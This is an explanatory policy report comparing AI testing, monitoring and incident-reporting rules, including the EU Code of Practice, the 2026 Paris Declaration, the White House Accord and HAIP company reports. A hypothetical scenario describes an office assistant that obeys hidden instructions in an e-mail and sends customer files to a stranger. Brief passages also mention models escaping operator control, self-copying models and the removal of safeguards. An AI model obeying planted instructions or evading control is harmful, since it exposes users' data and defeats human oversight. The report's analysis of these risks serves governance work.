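# Aligned principles for AI testing, monitoring and incident reporting across jurisdictions: what they can and cannot achieve

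## What the principles ask for and what it takes to apply them

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and voluntary commitments that governments and companies use to try to keep AI safe and its makers accountable. Much of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Since 2019, governments and AI companies have repeatedly signed statements saying that developers should test a model before release, monitor how it behaves afterwards, and report its failures.

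Each of those undertakings is a principle, meaning that it describes what somebody should do but gives no measurable test of whether they did it. An operational standard is precise enough that two competent people checking the same facts would reach the same verdict. Turning a principle into a standard is slow even within one country, and it gets harder when the companies and the people affected are in several.

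### Testing, monitoring and reporting

Testing, or evaluation, means giving a model structured tasks to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined person can make it do. The results depend heavily on which version of the system is tested. Testing a model without its safeguards shows which harmful abilities it has, while testing it with them in place shows how much risk remains for the public. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) that evaluators keep these two findings separate. It also warns that the same model can receive different verdicts under different benchmarks and attack exercises.

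Monitoring begins at release and lasts until the developer withdraws the model. It is needed because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. It involves checking complaints, usage records and outside research for signs of problems.

Reporting means passing what the company has learned to people who can use it, such as a regulator, another company or the public. Some schemes also cover near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not.

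What a company finds will usually be one of the following:

- A risk is a possible harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. Example: a model might help an inexperienced person carry out a cyberattack.
- A vulnerability is a specific weakness that someone can exploit. Example: an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and obeys them.
- A limitation is something the system does badly with no attacker involved. Example: a model gives less accurate medical answers in Swahili than in English.

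Who should hear about a problem depends on whether it is a limitation, a vulnerability or a risk. A company would normally tell users about a limitation at once, since they need to work around it. It would first report a vulnerability privately to whoever can fix it, because early publication helps attackers. A risk is an estimate, so the company has to revise it as evidence comes in.

### From principle to evidence

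The principle "monitor after release and report incidents" sets no minimum for either activity. A company that reads its complaints inbox once a year and mentions one failure in a blog post could fairly claim to have followed it.

The European Union has gone further than most jurisdictions in specifying details that the principles leave open. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", to report serious incidents. Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, sets out how to do this in practice.

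Who reports? The company that provides the model and has signed the Code. To whom? The AI Office, which is the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and national authorities where applicable. The event and the deadline go together:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due, counted from when the company becomes aware of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days (48 hours) |
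| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days (120 hours) |
| Death of a person | 10 days (240 hours) |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days (360 hours) |

Outages and breaches take priority over deaths, probably because an outage or a breach can keep spreading while the company writes its report.

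The reporting deadline starts to run even if the company has no proof of its model's role, because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. A company that doesn't look for incidents may never learn of them, so signatories undertake to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also undertake to tell users, and the firms that build on their models, where to report incidents.

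The company's first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities. The company then adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the documentation for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission added a form for this information, as Digital Policy Alert noted in *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

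Two officials who compared the company's internal alert with the time stamp on its report would agree on whether the report was late. But they might disagree on whether a harm was "serious" or a suspicion "reasonable", so even this rule is only partly an operational standard.

The table also simplifies the legal position. The duty to report is law, but the Code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies with the Act in another way. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the objectives set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

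### Why borders and technology stacks both divide responsibility

The EU rule works most easily when one company holds all the facts. Many AI services do not meet this condition because different firms often run the layers of the technology stack that produces what the user sees: chips and cloud computing, the model, safeguards, the application and agent tools.

In a hypothetical case, a Canadian company develops a model that runs in a cloud company's data centre in Japan. A firm in Singapore uses the model to build an office assistant that can read e-mail and send documents. Shopkeepers in Brazil use the assistant. It reads a message containing hidden instructions and sends several hundred customer files to a stranger.

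Knowledge of the failure and the means to repair it are divided among the parties in the stack. The shopkeepers see the damage but not the cause. The Singapore firm has the record of what the assistant did and chose the permissions that allowed it. The cloud company can shut down the machines, though its contracts may bar it from reading the data that passes through them. Only the Canadian developer is well placed to judge whether the model has a general weakness that puts other applications at risk.

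Each country has legal power over a different part of the incident. The victims are in Brazil, but none of the companies are. Canada's authorities can reach the developer, but they may have no reason to open a file without a local victim. Even with an excellent reporting law, either government could receive a report that lacks the most useful information, or no report at all.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the same spread of responsibility for AI agents across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that no single actor can make an agent reliable and secure. The usual answer is to hold each actor responsible for what it controls. The World Internet Conference would assign duties according to who actually controls the model, interfaces, permissions and application. Signatories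 of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) accepted that each actor is accountable according to its role. Under that approach, the Singapore firm is responsible for the broad permissions, and the Canadian developer is responsible for the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

That is sensible, but it does not settle which firm files the report or what obligations the other firms have to it. Open-weight models make the problem worse because anyone can download and run them, so the developer may have no record of their use and no way to shut them down.

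### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

Governments have several ways to make their rules fit together, and the terms for these are used loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats harmonisation and interoperability as names for much the same aim, a simpler regulatory landscape. The terms are still worth distinguishing because they require very different things of governments.

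TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a forum of American and European consumer groups, defines harmonisation as turning two differing standards or procedures into one. In the invented case, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Brazil would all adopt the same definition of a reportable incident and the same reporting deadline. At least one of them, and probably all four, would have to change its law.

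Interoperability means that countries can keep different rules and still use each other's evidence. Faveri and colleagues compare it to the shipping container, which fits lorries, trains and ships even in countries with different traffic laws. A common reporting form could do the same for AI incidents. Brazil might require a report within three days and Canada within ten, but each could still read the other's reports. The European Commission takes this approach in its draft guidance on serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), which aims to align EU incident monitoring with the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) where possible.

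Mutual recognition means that a check done in one participating country counts in all of them. The model case is chemicals, where all 38 OECD members and seven other countries accept safety tests from a laboratory in any one of them, which saves about €309 million a year. They can do this because the laboratories first agreed to follow common test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

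Agreements made without that groundwork have a poorer record. In 1998 the United States and the EU concluded a mutual recognition agreement for six sectors of goods. Each side kept its own rules and agreed only to trust the other side's laboratories to test against them. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found that only two of the six sectors were in operation, covering a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected. They stress that such agreements take time and specialist staff, and that they fail when regulators do not trust each other's systems.

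AI testing is closer to the second case than to the first. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that a system is safe, says that outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce safety evidence partly because there are no standard evaluation methods. A government can hardly recognise a foreign test if it cannot tell what the laboratory measured. For now, common forms and comparable methods look like the more realistic goal.

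### Four questions to put to any agreement

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing for shared technical protocols alongside AI laws, describes the major regimes as sharing objectives but carrying them out in incompatible ways. Four questions help to find where a particular agreement fails.

1. Do the parties define the thing alike? If one country counts near misses as incidents and another counts only actual harm, adding their totals together produces a meaningless number.
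2. Do they measure it alike? Two laboratories can agree on what a dangerous cyber capability is and then set tasks of different difficulty, or give the model different tools. The EU Code's test of reproducibility is useful here: other people should get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.
3. Do they act at the same trigger? A trigger is the event or test result that obliges someone to do something. One company may pause a release when a model reaches a certain score, and another may only begin a review.
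4. Can anyone check and compel? Checking takes access to records and models. Compelling takes legal power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Governments seem to have got further with writing rules than with applying them. The World Internet Conference scored 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI. About two-thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only around a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and a similar share had settled who in the AI ecosystem is responsible for what. Fewer than 30% had them for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, which were scored together as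 one indicator.

These figures are rough. The scoring used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it could have missed confidential reporting channels. On the other hand, 13 of the 24 countries are high-income, and high-income countries scored better overall, which suggests that the worldwide shares are lower.

### The main instruments, 2019 to 2026

The instruments below differ greatly in legal force. Faveri and colleagues and the World Internet Conference cover most of them.

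- **2019:** The OECD adopts its AI Principles, an early reference point for national policies.
- **2023:** The G7 launches the Hiroshima AI Process, which produces guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers.
- **November 2023:** 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in the United Kingdom.
- **May 2024:** Companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
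- **2024:** The EU adopts the AI Act, a binding law whose duties apply in stages.
- **November 2024:** National AI safety institutes form an international network, now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- **February 2025:** The Paris AI Action Summit statement gains 62 signatories, without the United States or the United Kingdom.
- **February 2025:** The OECD publishes a common reporting framework for AI incidents.
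- **July 2025:** The European Commission releases the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on frontier AI.
- **January 2026:** South Korea's AI Basic Act enters into force.
- **February 2026:** The international network publishes points of consensus on automated evaluations.
- **July 2026:** The United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
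- **July 2026:** 29 countries sign an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **August 2026:** The Commission's power to enforce the EU rules on general-purpose models begins.
- **November 2026:** Nine heads of state or government and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

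## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 heads of government, AI executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced a short declaration on the safety of advanced AI, covering testing, monitoring and incident reporting. The declaration is a diplomatic statement and creates no legal duties. Unlike most such statements, companies as well as governments signed it.

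The Declaration's text varies slightly with the publisher. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version on Government.nl both include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, since no later clause in the Dutch version mentions verification. But the Declaration names no depositary, the office that would normally keep a treaty's authentic text and list of parties.

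### Who signed

The lists of signatories differ too.

- **9 November, Canadian list.** Six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. Four civil-society signatories: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.
- **10 November, Dutch list.** Nine states: the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies: the same ten without Sakana AI. No civil-society groups.

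The company's absence may be a clerical error, because Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted ten companies on the evening of 10 November. The Declaration remains open to new signatories, so any count should include the date it was made.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting all the same.

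### What the signatories promised

The Declaration has three commitments: a common evaluation framework, responsibility and accountability, and information sharing with early warning. Each contains clauses of very different strength. The table sorts the clauses by verb, from firmest to weakest, and lists what an outside checker would need to confirm that each has been kept.

| Verb | Who | Undertaking | What a checker would need |
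|---|---|---|---|
| commit to implement | Developers | Mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including in training and internal use | A demonstration that the shutdown works, and the name of whoever can order it |
| commit to disclose | Developers | Model capabilities, limitations and known risks | A minimum list of contents, and a date tied to each release |
| commit to offer | Governments | Secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers | A working channel in each country, and a law against retaliation |
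| agree to publish | All | Non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository | The format, a host, a deadline, and a rule on what counts as sensitive |
| commit to ensure | All | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | The authority and the standard, country by country |
| are committed to establishing | All | A common framework for evaluation and risk management | A drafting body and a due date |
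| are committed to | All | Information sharing, reporting and early warning systems | Who alerts whom, about what, and within how many hours |
| are committed to working on | Developers | A clear governance structure with independent oversight | A date for finishing the work, and a test of independence |
| recognise the importance | Developers | Internal rules requiring continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and attack exercises | A promise to adopt such rules |
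| recognise the need | Governments | Laws that settle who answers for large-scale damage | A promise to propose such laws |
| recognise the value of | All | Aligning incident classification and sharing timely information on serious incidents | An agreed classification and a named recipient |
| acknowledge | Developers | The risk that people remove or get round a model's safeguards | Some action to check |
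| exploring whether | All | A cooperation mechanism for incident reporting | Somebody to do the exploring, and a date for the answer |

More than half of the rows contain "commit" or "agree", which is firmer language than one might expect in a summit text. But the Declaration contains no deadlines, so a company that has published nothing in the standard format by 2030 could say that it still intends to.

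The signatories want a common evaluation framework with shared standards and tools for testing frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape their operators' control. The promise to publish findings in a standard format comes closest to an operational standard. Once the format is set, someone checking compliance could open the repository and see whether a developer's results were there.

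Nobody has the job of writing that format. The signatories recognise that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science can help to make results comparable, but they give it no mandate. They also do not say who decides which findings are sensitive. There are good reasons to withhold some results, such as a working method for a cyberattack, but a developer that decides alone could also withhold embarrassing ones. The signatories are even less definite about the contents of the repository, saying only that it "could" hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

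**Responsibility and accountability.** The strength of the promise to comply strictly with national safety standards depends on what each country has already done, though it sounds like the toughest promise in the document. For France, Finland and the Netherlands, the EU AI Act provides rules and a supervisor. In a country whose authorities have set or recognised no standard for frontier models, the promise requires nothing of companies.

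Developers also undertake to support outside evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices is the most important qualification, because a company that already gives outsiders no access to its models can continue to refuse it without breaking the promise.

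The shutdown clause is better. It extends to training and internal use, which matters because a model can cause trouble before any customer uses it. An inspector could ask for a drill and watch whether the model stops. The clause covers only operations "within their control", which is realistic but leaves out open-weight models that other people run. For those models, the developers only acknowledge the danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests). They say that addressing it should preserve the benefits of open-weight development, but they promise no particular measure.

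Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders. The lack of such a rule left the Brazilian shopkeepers in the earlier example with no obvious authority to turn to. The governments are right about this gap, but they have not committed to closing it.

**Information sharing and early warning.** Governments, researchers and developers are "committed to" reporting and early warning systems and call rapid alerts essential, but on the details they only recognise the value of agreeing on incident categories, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They want the sharing to cover serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and "precursor signals" of serious harm, but they define none of these terms. Precursor signals would presumably include some near misses.

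In the preamble, the signatories speak of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting, but the Declaration specifies no recipient, form or time limit for reports. The EU Code gives companies as little as 48 hours to report a serious incident.

The whistleblower clause in the same commitment is an exception. Each government undertakes to give employees and others a confidential way to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. It is fairly easy to tell whether a country has such a channel, and a government can create one without waiting for the other signatories.

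### How it compares with the September texts

Seven weeks before the Paris meeting, a larger group of governments had asked for more. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September, carried the names of leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and of the President of the European Commission. The next day the count was 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among them at that point.

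Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway put their names to both texts, which makes the differences in wording telling:

- **Testing before release.** The Call wants companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment. The Declaration contains no explicit duty to test a model before release.
- **Outside evaluators.** In September the governments wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". In November the developers offered support where appropriate.
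- **Thresholds.** The Call envisages an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Declaration has neither the institution nor the thresholds.

The most likely explanation is that the companies had to sign the second text but not the first, and it is easier to demand mandatory testing of companies whose agreement is not needed. The Call also has weaknesses. Its signatories do not say who would make the testing mandatory, and they ask UN members only to "explore" creating the institution. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a Future of Life Institute statement from the same week, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but wanted practical solutions.

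The Declaration also covers matters that the Call leaves out, including shutdown mechanisms, whistleblowers, a public repository and liability for damage, so it is not simply a weaker version of the Call.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a bargain between the US government and AI companies. Six firms signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The Accord has four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). It is "morally binding", which means that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"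 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Yet the Accord now has deadlines, which the Declaration lacks. The White House's AI task force and the developers agreed on them in early December, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies are to have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline, and a safety team could consist of two people with no authority. Even so, on 1 January a journalist will be able to ask each company whether it met the first deadline, and no clause of the Paris text allows for a similar yes-or-no question.

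Anthropic and OpenAI have obligations of a sort under both documents. Google and Meta joined the White House process and stayed out of the Paris one, while Microsoft and Mistral AI did the reverse. If the Paris signatories build their repository, it may well lack results from Google and Meta, so a government that wanted to compare the leading models would have to look for those results elsewhere.

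A fourth text, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in early December. Developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted its ten principles for human-centred AI, but LaCasse says it is unclear how binding they are.

### Are non-binding texts worth having?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Declaration lacks the means to make signatories comply. Stanciuc's report on the signing adds a separate complaint, that the Declaration sets no shared risk limits. Such a limit could be a dangerous capability that all signatories agree no model may have.

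Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had predicted in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI") that companies would abandon, sidestep or ignore voluntary principles. The group would prefer a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. Such a body could set common red lines for AI and check that developers respect them. More than 300 public figures, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, have backed the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, a global call for red lines that CeSIA helped to organise.

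CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts") cites the European Commission as an example of a body with enforcement powers. Its powers over the makers of general-purpose models include, as a last resort, fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. CeSIA worries that the Commission may not use these powers.

The Declaration's wording fully supports the complaint about limits, because it sets no threshold. The effect is clearest in the shutdown clause. A developer that builds an excellent shutdown mechanism, sees its model behaving dangerously and leaves the model running has still kept its promise, because it agreed to have the mechanism but not when to use it. The Declaration mentions "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" but does not specify what events should trigger them.

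CeSIA is mostly right that the Declaration lacks enforcement. It provides for no inspections of its own, no penalties, and no procedure for expelling a signatory that breaks its commitments. The one qualification is the clause on national standards, which places compliance under the oversight of national authorities. Those authorities may have real powers, as in the EU, but the powers come from domestic or EU law and would exist without the Declaration.

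Supporters of non-binding texts have three main arguments, and the Declaration gives each of them some help.

One is speed. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty usually takes years, during which frontier models change a great deal. The Paris text was signed seven weeks after the Call for Control and six weeks after the Accord. But testers need the common framework, and without a deadline or a drafting body, the signatories have no particular reason to produce it quickly.

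Another is wide membership, since governments more readily sign agreements that cannot be enforced against them. The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, a separate event, shows both the benefit and the drawback. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) lists China and India among the signatories of the summit's statement. The columnist Parmy Olson called the statement vague and thought it did almost nothing to make AI safer. The British government declined to sign, partly because it saw too little "practical clarity on global governance", according to a spokesperson quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

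The 2026 text has much more to do with safety, but the Dutch list of its signatories, which includes Britain, has only nine states. Two meetings of such different sizes fit the idea that governments must choose between breadth and content, but they cannot prove it. Soft wording also failed to win over the United States and China, the two most important absent states.

The Declaration did better with companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, though they could not have signed a treaty, since ordinarily only states and international organisations become parties to one. All three companies are American, and the US government did not sign. The Declaration's main merit is probably that, for now, it gives other governments a public promise from these firms that they could not have obtained through Washington.

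The remaining argument is that a voluntary text can become the basis of a law. According to Open Magazine, the White House is considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. Parts of the Paris text would be easy to turn into law. A parliament could make the promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks into a usable rule by adding a minimum list of contents and a publication date. It could do the same with the whistleblower channels. The passages that begin with "recognise", which include most of the detail on incident reporting, would be much harder to turn into law.

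The Declaration also risks delaying regulation. A company that has signed it can tell legislators that the problem is already being dealt with, and a government that would rather not regulate has a reason to agree. The Declaration is too recent for anyone to know which use will prevail. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. If the signatory governments want firmer wording, they could start at the G20 by proposing a reporting deadline and naming a body to receive the reports.

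## Company reports under the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct

The signatories of the Paris Declaration want companies to publish evaluation findings in a standard format. No such format exists yet, but there is a standard questionnaire about company practices. Since February 2025, companies have been able to use it to report publicly on how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. The OECD runs the scheme and had published 60 reports by the end of November 2026. The reports are good evidence of what companies will write when governments supply the headings and let companies decide the rest.

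### The Code

The G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) lists eleven actions, four of which cover testing, monitoring and reporting.

- **Action 1, testing.** Developers should look for risks throughout development and especially before release, using their own testers and independent outsiders. The G7 lists dangers to consider "as appropriate", including help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and discrimination.
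- **Action 2, monitoring after release.** Developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to keep records of reported incidents and to offer rewards to outsiders who disclose weaknesses responsibly.
- **Action 3, publishing limitations.** Each significant new release should come with a public report on what the system can do, where it performs badly and what it should not be used for. The report should include the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its faults.
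- **Action 4, sharing incidents.** Developers should "work towards" sharing incident information with each other, governments and researchers. (The OECD's common framework for incident reports is a separate project.)

All four are principles. Action 3 comes closest to an operational standard because it calls for a report with listed contents for each significant release. But the developer decides which releases are "significant" and how much detail counts as "meaningful". Action 1 has no pass mark, so a developer that finds a serious danger can apply whatever mitigation it thinks appropriate and still release the model.

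### The questionnaire

The G7 also promised in the Code to develop ways to monitor whether companies follow it. It gave that job to the OECD the following year, as the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The result was the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in seven parts: risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incident management, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider human interests.

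To take part in version 1, an organisation had to be based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. China is in none of these groups, so companies based there could not report.

The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The table uses the OECD's list of reports as of 30 November 2026.

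| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 39, mostly open-ended | Same seven themes, with tick boxes added to several questions, and new material on AI agents |
| Intended for | Organisations developing or deploying advanced AI | The same, but with model developers, application developers and deployers steered to the questions that fit their role |
| Reports | 25, all in 2025 | 31 published on 2 October 2026, and 4 in November |
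| Countries | Japan 9, United States 7, Canada 2, Germany 2; Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea 1 each | France 10, Japan 8, United States 7, Canada 4, South Korea 2; Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania 1 each |

Reports from France rose from none to ten in the year it held the G7 presidency. Similarly, Japan, which started the process, had the most reports in the first round. Encouragement from a host government probably explains more of the participation than customer demand does.

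OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce have reported under both versions, and Cohere joined in 2026. Google and Amazon took part in the first round, but Meta and xAI did not. Participants also include RATP, which runs public transport in Paris and joined in 2026, and a preparatory school in South Korea, which has reported twice.

Organisations' answers are barely checked. Under version 1, the OECD confirmed that the organisation was in an eligible country, that it had answered every question and that its links worked, but did not assess the substance. According to the notice on the current list, the OECD does not review, screen or verify the content before publication. A place on the list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

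The only sanction is removal from the OECD's list of participants. Under the version 1 rules, which the OECD repeated during the pilot of version 2.0, it may remove an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its own report. The OECD does not investigate the answers itself, so a journalist, customer or employee would probably have to find the discrepancy.

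### What the submissions contain

The OECD has analysed both rounds. Its report on the first 20 submissions was mostly descriptive. The OECD (2025) found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Each organisation answers open questions in its own way, so it is hard to say how many are doing this or how well the methods work.

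In an outside study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed people working on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. Most did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

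The tick boxes in version 2.0 have since made some counting possible. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) introduces the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, and a follow-up, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives figures for AI agents, which can act through other software with little supervision:

- 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents.
- 20 of those 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying the risks that agents bring.
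- 16 of the 26 describe how they deal with agents in managing risk over a system's lifetime.
- 8 of the 26 (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

The last figure is the most worrying. In the earlier example of the office assistant in Brazil, the model's behaviour and its permissions together caused the damage. A test of the model alone could easily miss that combination, and fewer than a third of these organisations describe an assessment designed to catch it. Some of the others may do such assessments without mentioning them, and the eight that describe them may do them less thoroughly than their reports imply.

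### One question, three answers

Question 1b of the first version covers how an organisation finds vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse throughout a system's life, including after release. Three large American companies answered it in April 2025.

| Company | Answer to question 1b | Length of whole report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Before release: internal tests, red-teaming and outside collaborations. After release: automated classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis to detect misuse | 30 pages |
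| Anthropic | A reference to three sections of its online Transparency Hub, one of them called "Post-Deployment Monitoring" | 10 pages |
| Microsoft | Threat modelling, impact assessments, customer feedback, incident response and learning programmes, external research, and red-teaming | 60 pages |

Readers can compare the methods that OpenAI and Microsoft name. Both companies use red-teaming and look for problems before and after release. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also lists a form for reporting odd model behaviour, a bug bounty programme (payments to outsiders who find security flaws), and a register that assigns each identified risk an owner until it is resolved. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission includes customer feedback among its main sources, which makes sense for a company that sells largely to other businesses.

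The reader cannot tell which company is better at finding vulnerabilities. The answers do not show how many each company found in the past year, how serious they were, how long they took to fix, or whether staff or outsiders noticed them first.

Adding those numbers would help only if the companies counted the same thing. OpenAI takes reports of unwanted model behaviour through one channel and security flaws through another. Suppose it counted only the security flaws, while Microsoft also counted every successful attempt to bypass a model's restrictions with prompts. Microsoft's total would look far worse just because it counted more kinds of problem. Even with a shared definition, a high total could mean that a company's products are weak or that it searches hard for problems. In its 2026 report, Microsoft called the lack of consistent measurement a major gap in the sector, according to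 IT Brief Australia.

Most of the answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are links to the company's own website. A company that already publishes its practices has little reason to copy them out, and the linked pages may contain more than a short answer would, so linking isn't necessarily evasive. But Anthropic can edit those pages at any time, and a reader who follows a link in 2026 may not find what the company was telling the public in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report, even if they have to copy and paste.

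OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. These answers are easy to compare because they give so little detail. A company that reads one such report a year could truthfully answer "yes". The tick boxes in version 2.0 have the same weakness, though the free text beside them should reduce it.

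### Crosswalks

A company that operates in several countries may have to describe the same practice under several frameworks. A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another, so the company can see where its existing paperwork is sufficient.

In June 2026 CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris Declaration, compared HAIP 2.0 with the EU's rules (the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice). *Bridging frameworks* (2026), an OECD guest post by CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the HAIP questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. That is about 46% of all the questions, and those rated "partial" could still differ considerably from the EU requirements.

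Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company can reuse much of its EU evidence in a HAIP report. This is plausible, but it does not follow that a HAIP report can supply the evidence required in the EU. For example, OpenAI wrote in its HAIP report that it logs significant incidents, investigates their root causes and keeps the records, whereas the EU Code requires a report on each serious incident by a deadline. An EU official who received only the HAIP answer would know that OpenAI has a procedure, but not whether anything had gone wrong or whether the company had reported it in time.

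HAIP reports also have a different audience from incident reports to a regulator. HAIP reports are public, and the OECD tells companies to leave out confidential information. An incident report to a regulator may be useful precisely because it contains details the company would never publish.

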